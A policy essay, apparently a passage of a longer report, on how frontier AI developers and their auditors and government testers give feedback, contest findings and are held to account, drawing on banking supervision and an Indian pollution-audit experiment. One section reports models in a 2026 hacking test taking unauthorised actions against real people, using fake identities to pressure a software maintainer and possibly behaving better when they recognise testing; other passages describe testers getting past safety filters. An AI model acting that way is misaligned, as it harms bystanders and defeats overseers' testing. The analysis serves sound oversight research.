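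| AAL-3, high | Years. Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company's claims are very probably true, and it has no large undisclosed training run | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Permanent. Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The company complies, even on the assumption that it is trying hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

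The important boundary is between AAL-2 and AAL-3, because audits at AAL-3 and above are meant to catch lies, rather than mainly mistakes and carelessness. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They think AAL-2 still needs investment in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets, and that the dates for the two highest levels depend on significant investment beginning soon.

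Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. These are small sums for companies that train frontier models, so access is probably a bigger obstacle than money. In the OpenAI investigation, for example, the investigators had less time and less access than an AAL-1 auditor would, though theirs was an inquiry into one incident rather than an audit. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions, as financial auditors do.

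An audit can also assess a system accurately but misjudge the company that runs it. The public chatbot may have excellent safeguards while employees use an internal version with far wider permissions. Those safeguards also do little if a thief can copy the weights and run the model without them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

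Even a correct finding can stop being true within days. An auditor might test a chatbot with a filter on and no web access, and conclude that it gives hackers little help. A month later, the company could relax the filter for some customers and give the model a browser. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding list the model version, safety settings and type of release it assumed. If any of these changed materially, the finding would lose its status or drop to a lower one until the auditor reviewed it.

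Letting an audit finding lapse automatically when a system changes reverses the default under the EU's AI Act, where a certificate generally remains valid until it expires or a notified body acts against it. If the finding lapses automatically, a slow review hurts the company rather than the public. It is hard to decide which changes should cancel a finding, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this. Developers adjust their systems constantly, and if every adjustment cancelled a finding, companies would give up on audits and readers would learn to ignore the lapses. Brundage and colleagues suggest different schedules for different subjects, with automated monitoring of settings that change daily, a review after each major release or incident, and a yearly or half-yearly review of management and safety culture.

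### What comes back to the developer

Government testing has produced the best-documented feedback so far. MeriTalk reports that CAISI announced its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that these also cover testing after release and in classified settings. Specialists from other agencies can take part and give feedback through a task force on national security. NIST calls the resulting product improvements "voluntary", so developers decide whether to fix the faults they hear about.

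(CAISI has a new name. The Commerce Department announced that an order of 29 September 2026 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) calls the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The cases below date from before the change.)

In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found two security weaknesses. At first they thought OpenAI's protections made both harmless. Further work showed that a sophisticated attacker could combine the weaknesses with another technique to get past the protections in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day of hearing about them.

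AISI's work with OpenAI lasted longer. Starting in May 2025, AISI attacked the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to cause biological harm. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, AISI attacked them again, and the two teams met about once a week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to product changes, and others led to further training of the systems that screen conversations or to better policy enforcement. By the end, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger.

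Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how government testers found a general way around an early version of the filters that screen conversations with its models. Anthropic decided to redesign the filters to address the whole class of weakness rather than block only that method. Anthropic concludes that working with testers over time uncovers more complex faults than a single evaluation does, because the testers come to know the system.

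The companies wrote these accounts and chose which cases to publish. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) endorses them but refers readers to the companies' own posts for details. Neither the companies nor the institutes report how many findings developers received but didn't act on, so the cases can't show how often feedback works. They are still specific enough to show that it can work quickly and that outside testers find faults a developer's own staff missed.

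The testers had advantages that a criminal would lack. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, let it read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Such access makes faults easier to find, but makes it harder to tell how dangerous each one would be in ordinary use.

Overseers can also report incidents to developers. On 3 August 2026, AISI told OpenAI that some models had gone beyond the scope of a test of hacking ability that had started on 25 July. OpenAI plans clearer procedures for such notices. An overseer that runs powerful models can cause an incident itself, and the developer then depends on the overseer to be open about it.

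Governments also know things about threats that developers can't easily learn. Anthropic worked on nuclear safeguards for AI with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, and with national laboratories. A private company couldn't lawfully acquire much of the relevant expertise by itself, and the government would have struggled to build the technical side alone.

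It is harder for a supervisor to tell a developer what has worked at other companies, because that information belongs to competitors. Kolt and colleagues suggest a rule of reciprocity, under which only developers that contribute safety information receive it. That gives each company a reason to join, but the companies that stay out may be the careless ones that most need the information. A supervisor could still help them by passing on a practice without naming its source.

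Government bodies can publish standards in draft so that developers can point out what won't work before the text is final. CAISI's predecessor published draft guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in July 2024, took comments and issued a revised draft in January 2025. ARI, an American advocacy group, proposes that developers file quarterly disclosures on how far they have automated AI research, and that assessments by accredited private verifiers inform the next round of standards. The EU's scheme does not require assessments to inform standards in this way.

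### Secrets on both sides

Developers have reasons to limit access. Weights, training methods and security plans are valuable to competitors and spies, and an auditor that works for several companies could leak one's secrets to another. Even the right to send prompts carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues point out that people have used it to extract training data and to copy a model's abilities.

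Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. If a developer sees the questions, it can train its model on them, which raises the score without making the model safer. In biology, the questions and answer keys may also contain dangerous information. An audit therefore needs to protect both sides' secrets, but most simple arrangements protect only one side's. When an auditor sends its questions over the internet, they arrive on the developer's computers, where staff can record them. Having auditors work on monitored laptops at the developer's offices protects the developer's secrets well but does little to protect the auditor's.

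The easiest remedy is for developers to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent, as Brundage and colleagues propose. They also suggest that auditors plant "canary" data, strings that appear nowhere else, among the questions. If a later model can reproduce one, it was probably trained on the test. But a canary reveals a leak only after it has happened, and a dishonest developer could delete the strings or reword the questions.

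A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip that hides its contents even from the machine's owner, relies less on promises. The developer puts in its encrypted model and the auditor its encrypted questions. A program that both have inspected runs the test and releases only the result, and the chip produces a cryptographic proof of which program it ran. OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, has tried out its software for this with Anthropic and AISI on Nvidia chips, but according to Brundage and colleagues only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

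The enclave has other limits besides size. Both sides have to trust the chip's maker, and the auditor needs separate evidence that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. A fixed program also works better for a fixed list of questions than for red teaming, where a good team designs its next attack after seeing how the last one failed.

An enclave also cannot remove the conflict between secrecy and feedback. To repair a fault, the developer usually has to see the input that caused it. OpenAI used attacks that AISI had discovered to improve its monitoring, after which those attacks could no longer fairly test it. An auditor can hold some questions back for the next round, but this withholds information that might have made the model safer in the meantime.

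The US government has gone further towards secrecy. Under Executive Order 14409, national security agencies measure models' hacking abilities against a classified threshold. If a model meets the threshold, participating developers give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners. Classification stops developers from training for the test, but it also stops most outside experts from checking whether the test is any good. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it. As of September, the White House had not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

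A developer must also consider who will receive its information after the regulator does. PBS News reports that officials at CAISSI were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A company that was willing to show its weaknesses to technical testers may be less frank if it expects political staff to hear about them.

### The evidence from banking

Frontier AI has no record of full supervision to study, but banking has a long one. The most useful evidence comes from *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, which Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser published in 2020. Simply comparing closely watched banks with others would be misleading, because supervisors spend more time on banks that already look risky. The three economists avoided this problem by using the Federal Reserve's division of the United States into 12 districts. A bank of a given size may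 be among the largest in its district or unremarkable, depending on where it happens to be.

Economists used records of supervisors' working time to show that the top-ranked banks in each district received more attention, even after allowing for size, complexity and risk. They then matched these banks with similar ones that ranked lower in their own districts. The banks that received more attention held safer loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in industry downturns, but did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits.

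This is good evidence that extra supervision can reduce risk without holding companies back, which is what Wills hopes for in AI. The evidence doesn't show which part of supervision reduced the risk. The banks may have benefited from advice or behaved better because someone was watching. All of them already had some supervision, so the result doesn't show the effect of introducing it for the first time. Bank supervisors can also measure capital and loan losses, while there is no agreed measure of how safe a frontier model is.

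The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows that supervision can fail even when supervisors have much of the right information. The bank had roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of its money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

The Federal Reserve's review of its own conduct, published that April, found that supervisors had not fully grasped how vulnerable the bank was becoming. Yet the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In 2020 and 2021, examiners noticed weaknesses in how it handled interest-rate risk, but they made no formal finding on that risk until November 2022. Supervisors spent more than seven months preparing an enforcement agreement over the bank's poor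 risk management, and the bank collapsed before they delivered it.

The supervisors did report their findings to the bank and had the power to act on them, but they escalated too slowly. A supervisor of AI developers could be slower still, since it would have less experience judging which warnings matter. One safeguard would be to set a deadline for each serious finding, after which the supervisor would escalate unless a senior official explained in writing why it should not.

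Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks, meet a higher standard of proof and demonstrate due process before acting. Michael Barr, who led the review, had become head of supervision in 2022 and wanted tougher rules, so he had some reason to blame the policy he inherited. The staff's complaint still matters for any two-way oversight, because a right of reply without time limits could make AI supervisors hesitate in the same way.

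## How developers contest findings and how government overseers are held to account

Overseers will sometimes be wrong, and developers are well placed to notice because their engineers know the systems better than outsiders do. But developers also have a reason to dispute correct findings. A useful right of reply lets a developer correct errors without negotiating the conclusion. It also ends soon enough that it doesn't delay supervisors from acting, as the demand for more proof seems to have done at Silicon Valley Bank.

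### Correcting a draft

Brundage and colleagues want companies to be able to correct a draft audit report without gaining undue influence over its conclusions, but a correction can be hard to tell from an attempt at influence. A company might correct a fact, such as the number of employees who can download a model's weights, or add evidence the auditor never saw, such as logs from a department the auditor didn't visit. If the correction or new evidence holds up, the auditor should change the draft. If the company instead accepts every fact but argues that the auditor judged it too harshly, that argument belongs in the company's published response, alongside the auditor's unchanged conclusion.

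New evidence also needs a date. Suppose a draft says that a company has gone months without monitoring the models its own staff use, and the company switches monitoring on the day it reads the draft. It can then truthfully say that the finding is out of date. But if the auditor deletes the finding, readers won't learn that the monitoring was off for months. The auditor should keep the finding and add that the company has since fixed the fault.

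Most of the protection against a developer steering an audit lies outside its reply to the findings. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own metrics and criteria, and to widen an audit when they find a problem. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor, and people moving between companies and auditors would face a cooling-off period. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full report even if the public got a shortened one. A company that persuaded its auditor to soften the public summary would then risk a regulator comparing it with the full report.

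Current practice gives developers more control than this. METR, an AI evaluation non-profit, reviewed one section of an internal Anthropic report on the risks of its models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing. Its comments led to small changes in wording and an improvement in method, but METR did not change any of its conclusions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and expect different terms in future.

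The disclosure helps, because readers know what Anthropic could have done and what METR says it did. But they can't tell how often Anthropic vetoes a review, since vetoed reviews are never published. Ten published reviews without redactions would be consistent with no vetoes or with five. A developer could solve this by giving up the right to block reviews while keeping the right to redact genuine secrets, or at least by publishing the number of reviews it had blocked.

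### Hearings under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Among these, Articles 91 to 94 set out how the European Commission and a developer deal with each other when the Commission has questions.

Before making a formal request, the Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and other information. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline, and warn the developer of the fines for false or misleading answers. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model if those answers are not enough to judge compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model, including its source code.

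Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that the evaluation revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Here too, the AI Office may talk to the developer first. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

Article 94 of the EU AI Act gives developers a right of reply, borrowed from the EU's general law on product checks, Regulation 2019/1020. Before taking a measure, the Commission must give the developer at least ten working days to respond. It must state the exact grounds for the measure and explain how the developer can challenge it. In an urgent case it may act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The developer can also go to the EU's courts, but the measure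 stays in force unless the court suspends it.

This right applies later than the one Brundage and colleagues propose, which applies to a draft. The Commission must hear the developer only before it takes a measure, and Articles 91 to 94 contain no right to see a draft evaluation. If the experts misread a test and the Commission then takes no action, the mistake can stay in the file and influence the next request. But developers have much less influence over the Commission than over a private auditor, which relies on the developer to renew its contract.

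The informal dialogue suits technical misunderstandings, which engineers can sometimes resolve quickly. It is riskier when the developer is offering commitments, because Article 93 does not require the Commission to consult researchers, rival developers or its own scientific panel before accepting them. The Commission could therefore close a case on terms that no outsider had examined.

### Appeals against bank examiners

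American banks have had a formal right to appeal since 1994, when Congress required each federal banking agency to set up an appeals process. A bank can appeal important findings, such as its examination rating or how examiners classified its large loans. The official who hears the appeal must not report, directly or indirectly, to the official who made the finding. Agencies must also protect a bank from retaliation by examiners if it appeals.

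The law lets an agency enforce its rules during an appeal, so a bank can't use an appeal to delay enforcement. Any similar procedure for AI would need the same rule. At the Federal Reserve, a first panel decides the appeal without deferring to the examiners. A bank that loses can go to a second panel, which considers only whether the first panel's decision was reasonable and supported by the evidence.

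The law professor Julie Andersen Hill found in *When Bank Examiners Get It Wrong* (2015) that few banks use these procedures. One likely reason is that a bank that wins an appeal will face the same examiners again the next year, and examiners have so much discretion that a ban on retaliation is hard to enforce. Frontier developers have far more money and better lawyers than a typical small bank, so an AI supervisor should probably expect more appeals than bank supervisors get.

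Agencies have also struggled to decide who should hear appeals. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) created a separate appeals office in 2021. It closed the office in 2022 and returned the work to a committee of senior officials, then proposed in 2025 to bring the office back. Senior officials understand examinations but may be reluctant to overrule colleagues. The problem would be worse in AI, where few people can judge a technical dispute about a frontier model and many of them work for a developer or the overseer.

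Only the bank can appeal its rating. If examiners give a failing bank a good rating, its managers have no reason to appeal, and its depositors, who would have reason to object, don't know about the rating because it is confidential.

### When only the developer can appeal

An invented example shows how one-sided appeals affect an audit. Suppose an auditor makes 100 findings about a developer. Twenty are adverse, meaning that the auditor reports a problem, and 80 are clean, meaning that the auditor reports none. Four findings in each group are wrong. The developer contests only adverse findings and gets five overturned, of which three were wrong and two were correct.

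| | Before the appeals | After the appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse findings | 20 | 15 |
| False alarms among them | 4 | 1 |
| Clean findings | 80 | 85 |
| Missed problems among them | 4 | 6 |
| Total errors | 8 | 7 |

The appeals reduced total errors from 8 to 7 and raised the share of adverse findings that are correct from 80% to 93%. But the corrected audit catches only 14 of the developer's 20 real problems, down from 16.

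Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a problem than to raise a false alarm. If a missed problem does *k* times as much harm as a false alarm, the total harm from errors is 4 + 4*k* before the appeals and 1 + 6*k* afterwards, so the appeals made things worse if *k* is more than 1.5. A false alarm might waste a few weeks of engineers' time, while an unnoticed hole in the safeguards against biological weapons could lead to many deaths. For the most serious findings, *k* is surely much higher than 1.5.

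By the same reasoning, one-sided appeals in general reduce harm only if they remove more than *k* false alarms for each correct finding they remove. If *k* is 10, more than ten of every eleven overturned findings must be false alarms.

Rejecting more appeals would reduce missed problems but leave more false alarms uncorrected. It's better to let a second reviewer challenge the clean findings. Suppose the reviewer does this as well as the developer challenged the adverse ones, uncovering three of the four problems the auditor originally missed and wrongly turning two correct clean findings into adverse ones. That leaves three missed problems and three false alarms, or six errors.

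Finding mistakes is harder for the second reviewer than for the developer. One in five adverse findings was wrong, and the developer knew which ones to look at. Only one in 20 clean findings was wrong, so a reviewer who rechecked 20 at random would expect to find one mistake. To do better, the reviewer needs tips from people who have seen something go wrong.

Some laws and proposals include procedures that could reopen a question the developer would prefer to leave closed. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August 2026, proposes that an incident report or a whistleblower could trigger a new examination. At a later stage, two separate examiners would cover each area of risk, and the government would settle any discrepancies between them. The EU's AI Act lets companies that build products on a general-purpose model lodge a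 complaint about its developer, and the EU's scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a risk.

### Court review and testing deadlines

A government that can stop a release can do more damage by mistake than a private auditor, so proposals to give it that power usually include limits. Some of these limits correct mistakes better than others.

ARI would let senior officials named in the law halt a model's development, internal use or release in an emergency. They could also order specific fixes or recall a model already in use. An order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. In that case, the order would stay in force during a quick court review, but would lapse if the court didn't rule within a fixed period. The government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and the developer could appeal if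 the court upheld the order.

This limit mostly corrects errors. A false alarm would delay the developer by a few days if the government had no case, and officials would soon have to justify the order to a judge. The public would have some protection in the meantime. But the timetable would be hard on an overseer without its own experts. If officials issued an order on a Friday evening, they would have until Monday evening to gather the technical evidence for court. ARI's plan for permanent government examiners would help, since they would already know the model. The law would also have to stop officials from issuing one 72-hour order after another on the same facts.

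A formal power to block model releases, subject to oversight by a judge, might restrain the American government more than the present arrangement does. According to ARI, the Trump administration is already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A developer can't easily prove that officials misapplied a criterion they never published.

Outside emergencies, ARI would have developers put the conditions for stopping in their own safety frameworks. If the developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, development or release would stop until they resolved the dispute. The developer would have a strong reason to produce evidence quickly, but the regulator would have little reason to hurry, so the rule needs a deadline for the regulator.

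ARI would give the regulator less room to correct its own excesses. The regulator could relax a technical requirement if safety research allowed it, but could never lower the margin of safety it had set. This limit would prevent companies from gradually weakening the rules. It would also make an overly strict standard hard to undo before the scheme expired, after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

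On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would make it harder for the government to block a model than ARI's plan would. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), officials would first have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under ARI's plan, they could block the model first and defend the order afterwards.

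Anthropic's test would mainly weaken the overseer. It would prevent some mistaken blocks and protect a company from officials who wanted to punish it for political reasons, but it would leave out many serious dangers. A model that helped thousands of people commit fraud or break into computers might do severe harm for years without causing a catastrophe. Officials would also struggle to stop a model that worried them but that they hadn't had time to test properly. Some of these missed problems would be permanent, because nobody can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them.

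OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published in June, proposes a different kind of limit. CAISI would test the most capable models before their public release, once it had the staff and equipment. It could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded. The law would also set a deadline for each test. If CAISI missed the deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

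The deadline would not correct a wrong finding. It would prevent long delays, which harm developers and their customers, but it would make the public bear the risk when CAISI was short of money. OpenAI calls for more funding, staff and secure computing for CAISI before the tests become compulsory. But Congress would set the budget each year, and the companies CAISI tests can lobby Congress.

A developer could also use up the testers' time by granting access late or answering questions slowly. Frances Kelsey got around the 60-day limit in American drug law by repeatedly finding the thalidomide application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. An AI law would need a similar rule that started the time limit only when the developer had handed over everything the testers needed.

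A missed deadline would matter less under OpenAI's plan than under a licensing scheme, because CAISI could not stop the release in either case. The main effect would be that the public gets less information. The plan also gives developers an unusually generous right of reply, since they answer the findings and then decide whether their own answers are good enough.

Both court procedures begin when the government wants to stop a model. If officials wrongly decide not to stop a dangerous model, a judge has no order to review.

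### AISI's July 2026 test

AISI doesn't issue orders, so developers have little to appeal against. But it can still do harm. In July 2026, some of the models it was testing acted against people who weren't involved in the test.

AISI ran an exercise 122 times to measure how well seven models could attack simulated computer networks. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), models took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted, spread over nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone came to harm.

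The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and AISI stopped every run within an hour. It published its report a week later.

AISI accepted part of the blame. It had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to find out the most that the models could do. It had not explicitly told them to leave real people alone, and some instructions contained a mistake that made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. AISI also had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models, and admits it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough. But it points out that the faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, because the model also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

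Anthropic's first public response was mild. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the company as saying the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about how to test capable agents safely. Both organisations then investigated and published separate analyses on 23 October.

In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) insists that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, then asks why this model didn't. The accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), describes experiments in simulated copies of the test. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly,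 that an attack would harm real people. AISI's researchers found similar but less prominent results in other companies' models.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the nine Mythos 5 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), which summarises both investigations, reports that Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". When Anthropic rated how far Mythos 5 had overstepped its task, it took into account that AISI's faulty instructions had made success "very difficult, if not impossible". It judged the deception more harshly because it had never before seen one of its models manipulate real people in this way.

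Anthropic also replayed the most serious run many times without a real internet connection. When it restarted the model from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays. This fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that real people might be harmed. Later in the attack, a similar edit made almost no difference. Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2% of replays without the edit and 5% with it. In AISI's experiments, the model kept taking unauthorised actions even as edits made it clearer that the target was a real person. Both results may be right because the two teams used different methods, but someone who read only Anthropic's would be more hopeful about early warnings.

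The most important disagreement was over why Anthropic's newer models started the attack in no more than 13% of replays. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. AISI could not rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised that they were being tested. If they did, their good results may not predict how they will act in ordinary use. Anthropic had no reason to contest a finding in its favour, so it helped that AISI could question it.

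AISI suspected that Mythos 5's bad excuses might be a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model settled on whatever conclusion let it continue. To confirm this, AISI would need to run more experiments and get information about the model's training, most obviously from the developer. A public exchange of analyses would be more useful if the developer also had to give the overseer the evidence needed to check them.

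AISI had a reputational interest in blaming the model, and Anthropic in blaming the test. But AISI published its own mistakes and Anthropic severely criticised its own model, so the facts they agree on are fairly believable. Tests built by one of Anthropic's evaluation partners were also faulty. Anthropic separately disclosed four incidents in which a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet, although the instructions said it had no internet access.

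AISI asked METR for an outside opinion on its own conduct. The two were still working out the scope of the review in August, so AISI had a say in what METR would examine. By late October, AISI was sharing transcripts and access with METR. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report had come out earlier that week, and the overlap suggests that few organisations can do this work.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, it announced that it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work, and AISI resumed most testing that week. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to Anthropic, AISI has also promised to run this type of hacking test without internet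 access until it has stronger controls.

All this happened with very few formal procedures in place. AISI belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers could replace its leaders or cut its budget, and Parliament can question the ministers. Those are clumsy remedies for a badly configured test. No standing body is responsible for inspecting AISI's tests, and much of what the public knows about the incident comes from what AISI chose to publish.

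Developers can punish AISI informally by withdrawing its access to their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that this access depends on the companies' goodwill. AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to contribute expertise to an industry-wide effort and does not seek to mandate requirements. Anthropic or OpenAI could have responded to the incident by withholding new models. The fear of losing access may make AISI more careful with its tests, but it could also make AISI more careful about criticising the companies that grant it.

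## Who checks the private auditors

AISI depends on developers for access, but a private auditor also depends on them for its income. Under the auditee-pays model, the developer chooses its auditor, pays it and decides whether to rehire it. Even without a bribe, an auditor that fears losing the next contract can go easy on the developer by giving it the benefit of every doubt. An outsider who has seen none of the evidence can't tell the resulting report from an honest one.

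Other industries have had this problem for decades. The best evidence on how much damage it does and how to fix it comes from factories in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and files a report with the state regulator. The scheme's written rules included sensible safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify any that filed false reports. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no audit firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row.

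Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe what happened when they and the regulator changed the rules for about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random. The experiment covered the 2009 and 2010 audits and made four changes:

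- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges never audited such plants themselves, so they had no clients to protect.
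- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also sent the colleges to plants that had kept the old rules, and found that auditors there often reported false readings. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. The repeat visits found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with only 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the law.

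The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors.

The new rules also reduced pollution at the plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

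The evidence on honesty is stronger than the evidence on pollution. Part of the pollution result comes from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and the estimated reduction shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. The researchers tested the four changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but that comparison wasn't randomised. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might fade over time if the people repeating the readings began to collude with the auditors.

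### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI may be what failed before the experiment. Gujarat already had certified auditors, limits on long relationships with clients and the threat of striking off. Most proposals for AI auditors rely on similar safeguards. In Gujarat these achieved little while plants chose and paid their auditors and nobody repeated the readings. (The regulator shares the blame, because it distrusted the audits so much that its staff barely reviewed them.)

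The threat of losing a licence could work even less well in AI, because an auditor would have so few clients. Suppose an auditor has *n* equally valuable clients. If it reports honestly on one of them, it loses that client and has *n* − 1 left. If it softens the report, it keeps all *n* unless someone exposes it, in which case it loses its licence and every client. If the chance of exposure is *p*, softening leaves it with *n*(1 − *p*) clients on average, which is more than *n* − 1 whenever *p* is below 1/*n*.

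An auditor with 15 clients, the most a Gujarat team could have, would stay honest if it faced more than a 7% chance of exposure. An auditor with three frontier developers as clients would need to face more than a 33% chance. But if someone other than the client assigns the auditor and guarantees its fee, the auditor no longer loses a client by reporting honestly, so even a small chance of exposure is enough to keep it honest.

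Random assignment and repeat checks therefore work better together. Duflo and colleagues point out that repeat checks alone are a weak incentive while auditors can still win business through a reputation for leniency. Random assignment won't help by itself if the fee is too low to pay for the work.

Unlike pollution, AI safety has no agreed measure. Two laboratories that sample the same chimney should get similar numbers. Some AI audit work is also repeatable, since a second team can run the same tests on a saved copy of a model or read the same logs. But an auditor's most important conclusions are judgements, such as whether a company's safeguards against biological misuse are good enough, and two honest teams could disagree about that. An accuracy bonus for judgements would mostly reward auditors for guessing what the second team would think. It would be better to limit such bonuses to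 work that another team can reproduce.

AI also has far fewer auditors than Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier developer in depth, and some of them will have conflicts of interest, so a random draw might have only one or two candidates. Each new auditor would also need months to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive. For frontier AI, preventing the developer from choosing its own auditor probably matters more than making the choice random.

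The factories cleaned up because the regulator punished the worst polluters. Governments and customers would learn more from honest audits of AI developers, but without penalties the audits might not change what the developers do.

### An auditor of auditors

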